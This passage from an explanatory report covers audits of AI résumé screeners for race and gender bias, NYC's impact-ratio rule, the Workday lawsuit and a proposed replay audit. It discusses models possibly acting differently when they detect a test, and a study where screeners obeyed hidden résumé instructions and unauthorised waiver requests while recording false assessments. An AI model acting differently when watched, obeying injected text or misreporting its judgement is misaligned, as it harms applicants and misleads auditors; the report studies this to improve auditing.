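| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 0.5 | 80% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | −0.7 | 53% | 10.3 | −1.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 0.5 | 83% | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 2.0 | 40% | 11.6 | 3.5 |

The pass rate explains more than half of the Meta gap only for Gemma-2 27B. For the other models, the advantage itself seems to have grown. Claude Sonnet 4's gap of 8.9 points implies an advantage of about 0.25 standard deviations. With the simple prompt, the same advantage would have produced a gap of about 6 points, but the actual gap was 1.1.

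These estimates are rough because a gap of 1.1 points is a net difference of only two or three decisions out of 222, and the models' assessments may not follow a bell curve. If the simple prompt left very few candidates near the pass mark, even a fairly large advantage could have gone unnoticed.

Changes in the pass rate explain some of the effects of reasoning. GPT-4o passed 59 percent of candidates when it answered directly and 80 percent when it reasoned first. That change alone would reduce its gap from 6.6 to about 4.8 points, and the observed gap was 3.9. The selectivity rule then lowered the pass rate to 20 percent. The bell curve has the same height at 20 percent as at 80 percent, so the gap should have stayed about the same, and it rose only to 4.6. There is little sign that the rule brought back a bias that reasoning had removed in GPT-4o. By contrast, Gemini's pass rate rose from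 49 to 87 percent with reasoning, which should have left a gap of more than 4 points, but the gap almost vanished.

### Imitation, recognition or a weaker instruction

A model might imitate the decision it expects from a particular employer. If it associates Meta with diversity programmes, naming the company could lead it to favour Black and female candidates even after the researchers deleted the diversity section. But models leaned the same way for General Motors and for a Palantir job in Texas. Simple imitation also doesn't easily explain the Japanese experiment. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* describes Japan's corporate culture as historically male-dominated, so a model imitating a typical employer there might favour men. The models may instead associate all large companies with diversity policies, whatever the country.

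Another possible explanation is that the short prompt looked like a test and the realistic one did not. The models would then have suppressed a preference for Black and female candidates when they detected a test, and acted on it otherwise. The usual concern is the reverse, that a model that detects a test will favour Black candidates to look fair. This explanation is still plausible, because two of the instructions explicitly warned against favouring any group, and a model that detects a test might try to treat everyone equally.

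The details of the experiment give this explanation little support. The realistic prompts contained the same anti-bias instructions as the simple ones, and those instructions are probably a stronger clue to a discrimination audit than anything on a careers page. The longest instruction advises recruiters who use a language model to "regularly audit outputs for patterns of bias". If suspicion reduced the gap, the gap should have been smallest with this instruction. With Meta's details, it was instead the largest, averaging 8.5 points in favour of Black candidates across the seven models, compared with 6.4 to 7.7 for the other instructions. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since the instructions differ in many ways and a general remark about audits may not make a model suspect one.

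A simpler possibility is that the added length made the anti-bias instruction less effective. The instruction came at the start of the prompt, and hundreds of words about Meta's values separated it from the résumé. Karvonen and Marks report no results for prompts without an instruction, so it is unclear whether the company details created a preference or only stopped the instruction from suppressing an existing one.

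### Measurements that would decide between them

Karvonen and Marks note that if a model detects that it is being evaluated, its behaviour alone may not show whether it is unbiased or only acting that way. But they did not ask the models what the prompts were for, and they searched the models' reasoning for mentions of race and gender, not for remarks about being tested. They published their experiment logs, so other researchers could search for such remarks, although finding none would be only weak evidence that the models had not detected an evaluation.

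A more informative experiment would show each model the simple and Meta prompts in separate sessions and ask an open question about each prompt's purpose. If a model described both as tests equally often, test recognition would be an unlikely explanation for the wider gap. If it described the simple prompt as a test more often, the researchers would still need to vary test awareness while keeping the employer's details fixed. They could do this in the open-weight models by editing activations linked to test awareness, much as Karvonen and Marks edited those linked to race. Test recognition would be the most likely explanation if strengthening test awareness reduced Mistral's 11.6-point gap without changing its pass rate, and a random edit of the same size did not reduce the gap.

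The pass threshold is easier to test. Researchers could make the simple prompt stricter until Claude Sonnet 4 passed 68 percent of candidates, as it did with Meta's details, and see whether the gap approached 8.9 points. They could also record the model's probability of answering "yes", as Tamkin and colleagues did.

Researchers could test the imitation explanation by attributing Meta's text to an invented company. If the gap stayed the same, Meta's reputation was not responsible, though the text might still suggest a certain kind of employer. They could then replace the text with an equally long passage about something irrelevant, such as office parking, and run every version with and without the anti-bias instruction. If the parking passage widened the gap as much as Meta's values did, but only when the instruction was present, the extra text probably weakened the instruction's effect.

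## Evidence from deployed screening systems

Very little public evidence shows how deployed screening systems treat real applicants. Karvonen and Marks wrote realistic prompts themselves, but an employer's system has its own instructions and résumé-reading software, and a recruiter often sees the result. Employers and software vendors hold the records of these systems' decisions, while outsiders get only some summary statistics and what is disclosed in court.

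### Selection rates in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate.

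If a tool selects 30 percent of White applicants and 24 percent of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 24/30, or 0.80. When a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

The 0.80 threshold that American regulators use comes from the four-fifths rule, a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978. The tool in the example just meets that threshold. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has complied with the audit requirement, though it may face a claim under other laws.

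These records have a big advantage over name-swap audits because the tool made the decisions in ordinary use, when there was no audit to detect. But the ratio compares different people, and groups of applicants can differ in their qualifications. The table shows two invented screeners that normally pass 50 percent of applicants with a certificate and 10 percent of those without one. The second also lowers every Black-named applicant's chance of passing by 6 percentage points.

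| | Ignores names | Penalises Black names |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants with the certificate | 50% | 50% |
| Black applicants with the certificate | 35% | 65% |
| White applicants selected | 30% | 30% |
| Black applicants selected | 24% | 30% |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Callback gap in a name-swap audit, favouring White names | 0 points | 6 points |

The screener that penalises Black names has a perfect impact ratio because its Black applicants were better qualified, while the screener that ignores names is close to failing. A name-swap audit would rank them in the opposite order. It would also not detect a problem if the job didn't need the certificate, since American law can forbid a requirement that disproportionately excludes one group without a good business reason.

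The ratio also depends on how selective a tool is. A gap of 1 percentage point gives a ratio of 0.80 if the selection rates are 4 and 5 percent, and 0.99 if they are 89 and 90 percent. In Gao, Jiang and Yan's audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, but it approved so many applicants that its ratio was about 0.98.

A published ratio may not describe the employer that publishes it. The city's rules let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and the calculation excludes applicants who don't state their race or sex. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs each of the other factors or overrides them. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice can therefore argue that it needs no audit.

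### The lawsuit against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, could eventually produce much better evidence. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's recruiting software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. The case concerns three features that employers can switch on, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the company's latest filings. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built these features, which are not necessarily language models like the ones in name-swap audits.

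The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. In May 2025, it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together, which required Mobley to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants, HR Dive reported. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the order minor despite the attention it attracted. The order decided a motion to dismiss, which tests whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim if everything they alleged were true.

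In June, Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately. On November 10, Workday asked the court to reject a class action and to break up the group of 15,000. The court is set to hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

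The May 29, 2026 order on what evidence Workday must hand over is probably the most important one for learning how deployed screeners behave. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that the plaintiffs asked for Workday's own bias-testing data and its customers' applicant data, and got neither. The court held that attorney-client privilege protects the bias tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. It also found that Workday has no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand. Meanwhile, some of the organisations that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed for applicant data had told them to ask Workday.

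The court ordered Workday to hand over equal-opportunity reports about its own staff because the company uses the same tools itself. The standard federal report counts employees by job category, race and sex, so on its own it would reveal little about whom the software rejected.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. If many companies follow this advice, some of the best evidence about deployed screening systems will never become public.

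Workday's November filings argue that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. It would be more useful to know how often each kind of employer responded to each group. A better comparison would follow the same employers before and after they switched a feature on, and check whether the gap between groups changed. This would be difficult for age because, according to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. Workday also says there is no evidence that its features ever scored most of the 15,000 people.

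### Six ways to ask for a judgement

Researchers who lack access to a working system can build one and test more than the model's reaction to names. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy and colleagues designed a screener and compared six ways of getting a judgement from it: a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four.

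They removed three required qualifications from a résumé to test whether each format detected a change that ought to matter. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs for which the model's average judgement fell.

| Model | Yes or no | Rating, 1–5 | Score, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

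When Nemotron answered yes or no, removing the qualifications made it shortlist candidates less often in only two of the 14 jobs. A format this insensitive to qualifications could also hide the effect of a name, so an auditor testing a deployed screener should first check that its output responds to differences in candidate quality. The checklist format had a different weakness. Models detected a missing required qualification between 26 percent (MiniMax) and 87 percent (DeepSeek) of the time.

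In a supplementary test by Roy and colleagues with 400 American first names, Nemotron showed 29 significant differences between groups, while three other models showed none. The researchers nevertheless summarise their name tests as showing little or no bias in any model. Nemotron gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. Both groups would have passed at a cut-off of 56, which best matched Nemotron's own yes-or-no answers. But if an employer interviewed only the highest scorers, the seven-point difference could decide who got an interview.

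A working screener also receives input that name-swap audits do not contain, such as staff requests for exceptions and instructions to the AI that some applicants hide in their résumés. Without safeguards, the models obeyed about 65 percent of requests from unauthorised staff to waive a requirement and as many as 96 percent of the hidden instructions. Telling the models who may grant exceptions and marking who wrote each piece of text reduced these rates to about 1 percent and below 6 percent respectively, although Nemotron still followed hidden instructions in one of the protected formats.

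In all 93 cases where an unauthorised request reversed a decision, the model's stated assessment also contained a new error or contradiction, such as recording that a candidate met a requirement when the résumé showed otherwise. An auditor who relied on an employer's records could mistake such an assessment for the one the model would have given without the request.

### A staffing company's test of a ranking system

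Many employers rank applicants with software called an applicant tracking system instead of asking a chatbot to judge them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit such a system. Most of the researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company. They present their results as a worked example on synthetic résumés, not as findings about a system in use.

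The researchers had language models write 100 résumés for each of five jobs, then make nine more versions of each that changed the candidate's apparent sex, age, origin, languages, distance from work or disability. A language model extracted each candidate's role, skills and education. An embedding model, the type Wilson and Caliskan tested, then measured how closely these details matched the job description.

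Their software applied nine fairness measures to the baseline and the nine other versions, producing 90 results. It passed 86, marked four for investigation and failed none. Average scores changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet on average, candidates moved four to five places in the ranking of 100, and 0.8 to 1.6 of the ten people on each shortlist were replaced.

The changes in ranking may have little to do with discrimination. Yashwant and colleagues ran the experiment once, so it is unclear how much the rankings would have changed if they had repeated the extraction on identical résumés. The extraction may also have discarded much of the personal information before the embedding model made any comparisons. That would be a property of any system built this way, and testing the embedding model alone would not reveal it.

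The ranking method has a more serious limitation. The software ranked candidates only against others with the same version, for example older women with a disability against one another. If it had deducted the same amount from each candidate's score, their order would not have changed, and every rank-based measure would have matched the baseline. Only the measure of average scores could have detected the penalty. Because the software ranked each version separately, ten candidates from each always made the shortlist, so the selection rates could not differ. The paper's "impact ratio" instead measures how many of the original ten stayed on the list, which is closer to a count of discordant pairs.

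To find out whether a trait keeps someone from getting an interview, an auditor should change that trait in one candidate's application at a time and rank that candidate against the original applicant pool.

### Recruiters who follow the recommendation

A 2025 experiment at the University of Washington suggests that human review removes little of the bias in AI screening. In one survey, 80 percent of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without such review.

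The researchers asked 528 people online to choose three of five candidates for interviews. Two were White men, two were equally qualified men who were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic, and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to obscure the study's purpose. Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. The researchers had set the recommendations themselves to control the bias.

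Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were severely biased, all favouring one race, participants followed them about 90 percent of the time. They also followed moderately biased recommendations, regardless of which group the AI favoured. The moderate condition is probably more relevant, because the researchers based its bias on rates they had measured in real models. Bias fell by 13 percent when participants began with a test of unconscious associations.

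The participants were not recruiters choosing their own colleagues, and they had nothing to lose from a bad choice. Experienced recruiters might rely on the AI less, or more if they had hundreds of applications to read. But if recruiters do follow most of the model's preferences, a gap in its recommendations should be a reasonable estimate of the gap in who gets interviewed. Neither the experiment nor a model audit covers what happens at the interview.

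### How a replay audit would work

A replay audit combines the real inputs of outcome records with the controlled comparison of a name swap. The employer, or an auditor working inside its systems, would take these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of past applications, including rejected ones, along with the postings they answered.
2. Restore the screener as it was, with the same model version, instructions, settings and résumé-reading software.
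3. Run each application unchanged several times and compare the answers with the recorded decision. This shows how much the decisions vary anyway and whether the restored system is accurate.
4. Make two copies of each application with new names that signal different groups. Change the name everywhere it appears, including the email address and the file name.
5. Run the copies separately, in the same format as ordinary applications, and keep the results away from recruiters.
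6. Count the discordant pairs and calculate the callback gap, then repeat the analysis with a planted control.

Both copies need a new name, because if the auditor compared an original with an edited copy, any trace of the editing would affect only one of them.

This replay design largely avoids distortion from evaluation awareness. Such awareness distorts an audit only if the model suspects a test more or less often during the audit than in ordinary use. In a replay, the two rates should be almost equal because the model receives the same instructions and nearly the same text as before.

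The closest precedents come from OpenAI. In 2025, Williams, Raymond and Carroll built evaluations from users' real conversations with the company's models. OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra on simulations of past coding tasks by OpenAI staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test far more often in these simulations than models' reasoning had in the original sessions, perhaps because the simulated workspace was recognizable as a test. Screening should be easier to replay than coding. A coding agent needs files and tools that respond as they did the first time, but many screening models read one application and return one answer, so an auditor can reproduce everything the model sees.

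### When the new name contradicts the résumé

Real résumés contain other clues to a person's background, and these may not fit a substituted name. Suppose an auditor gives the name Emily Walsh to an applicant who attended Howard University and led a Black students' association. The model may give more weight to the other clues than to the name, which would weaken the name's signal. It might also treat the combination as unusual, and either rate the candidate lower or respond as if it were being tested.

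Contradictions can create a gap even if the model has no racial preference. Let *a* be the model's preference for White names and *m* the penalty for a name that doesn't fit, both in percentage points. Among applicants who are really White, the White name fits and the Black name does not, so the measured gap is *a* + *m*. Among Black applicants it is *a* − *m*. If a share *w* of the sample is White and the rest is Black, the overall gap is

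measured gap = *a* + (2*w* − 1) × *m*

If there is no preference (*a* = 0), the penalty is 2 points and 80 percent of the sample is White, the audit would find a gap of 1.2 points in favour of White names. The auditor can correct this by calculating the gap separately for White and Black applicants and averaging the two results. In this example, the gaps are +2 and −2, which average to zero. The correction assumes that the preference and the penalty are the same size in both groups, and it requires the auditor to know the applicants' race, which many will not have stated.

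Another option is to use only applications that fit either name. These may have the least detail, in which case the sample would no longer represent the applicant pool. Gaebler and colleagues instead rewrote the conflicting details in the applications for teaching jobs they studied, including every applicant's college. The more an auditor rewrites, the less the test resembles a replay, and the model can no longer react to the details the auditor removed.

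### How many applications are enough?

The number of pairs an auditor needs depends on the gap they want to detect and on how often the two copies get different answers. Let *g* be the gap and *d* the share of discordant pairs, both as proportions. For a test at the 5 percent significance level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, the number of pairs is approximately

*n* = (1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*²

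If 3 percent of pairs are discordant and the true gap is 1 point, then

*n* = (1.96 × √0.03 + 0.84 × √0.0299)² / 0.0001 ≈ 2,350

In a sample of that size, about 47 pairs would favour one group and 23 or 24 the other. Detecting a half-point gap would take about 9,400 pairs. An auditor would also need more pairs if the screener were inconsistent. If 10 percent of pairs were discordant, detecting a 1-point gap would take roughly 7,800 pairs.

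Auditors need far more data to get the same precision from outcome records, because each applicant appears only once. To distinguish selection rates of 29 and 30 percent with the same reliability, they would need about 32,600 applicants in each group. A large employer could easily supply 2,350 past applications, but a small one might take years to collect them. The calculation also treats every pair as independent, so a sample from only a few job postings would have to be larger.

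### Who could run one?

Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the University of Washington experiment, said, "Getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible," citing sensitivity and privacy. Applicants gave their personal details to get a job, not to take part in research. Removing those details before sharing the data would protect applicants but could remove what the screener responds to.

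An employer could run the replay on its own computers to avoid sharing applications. The outside auditor would supply the names and the procedure, and would receive only the number of pairs and how often the system favoured each group. The auditor would still have to trust that the employer had drawn the sample fairly and restored the right version of the system. The dispute over Workday's records suggests that vendors and their customers may have to run a replay together, because the vendor has the software and the customers control the applications.

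Employers have a reason not to run a replay. If it found a gap, the result would be strong evidence against them in court unless their lawyers had arranged for it to be privileged, and then the public would learn nothing from it.

European law may make replay audits easier. The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk, as Yashwant and colleagues note. Developers will have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias, allow for human oversight and build in automatic logging, and employers will have to keep the logs. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act does not require replay audits, and an auditor could not run one from a log that records only when the system ran and what it decided, because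 a replay also needs the full application and the exact instructions.

### Do audits predict later decisions?

None of the audits described so far compared its result with the same system's later decisions about real applicants. Without that comparison, the claim that an audit predicts how a screener will behave in use depends on how closely the audit resembles real use. Roy and colleagues state that their experiments do not establish whether a screener's judgements predict employment outcomes.

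Karvonen and Marks's results allow a rough test of whether short audits predict behaviour in more realistic settings, because they ran seven models with both a short prompt and one that included details about Meta. If short audits are predictive, the models with the largest gaps on the short prompt should also have the largest gaps on the longer one. The correlation between the two sets of average race gaps is only about 0.19, though it rises to about 0.65 if the gaps are compared by size alone, regardless of which group they favour. The two correlations differ because of Gemma-3 12B, the only model that favoured White candidates on the short prompt, which had the second-largest gap in favour of Black candidates with Meta's details. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and most of the gaps on the short prompt were too small to rank reliably. Three models tied for the smallest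 gap on the short prompt, and their gaps with Meta's details ranged from 2.1 to 8.4 points.

A proper test would need several employers with different screeners. The researchers would first audit each system with invented profiles and publish the gap they expected in real applications. For the next few months, each employer would run two renamed copies of every new application alongside the original, without showing recruiters the results. If the systems with the largest predicted gaps also had the largest gaps on these applications, the audit would have some predictive value. The researchers could test several audit designs on the same systems with little extra work, since the hardest part is getting the employers to agree.
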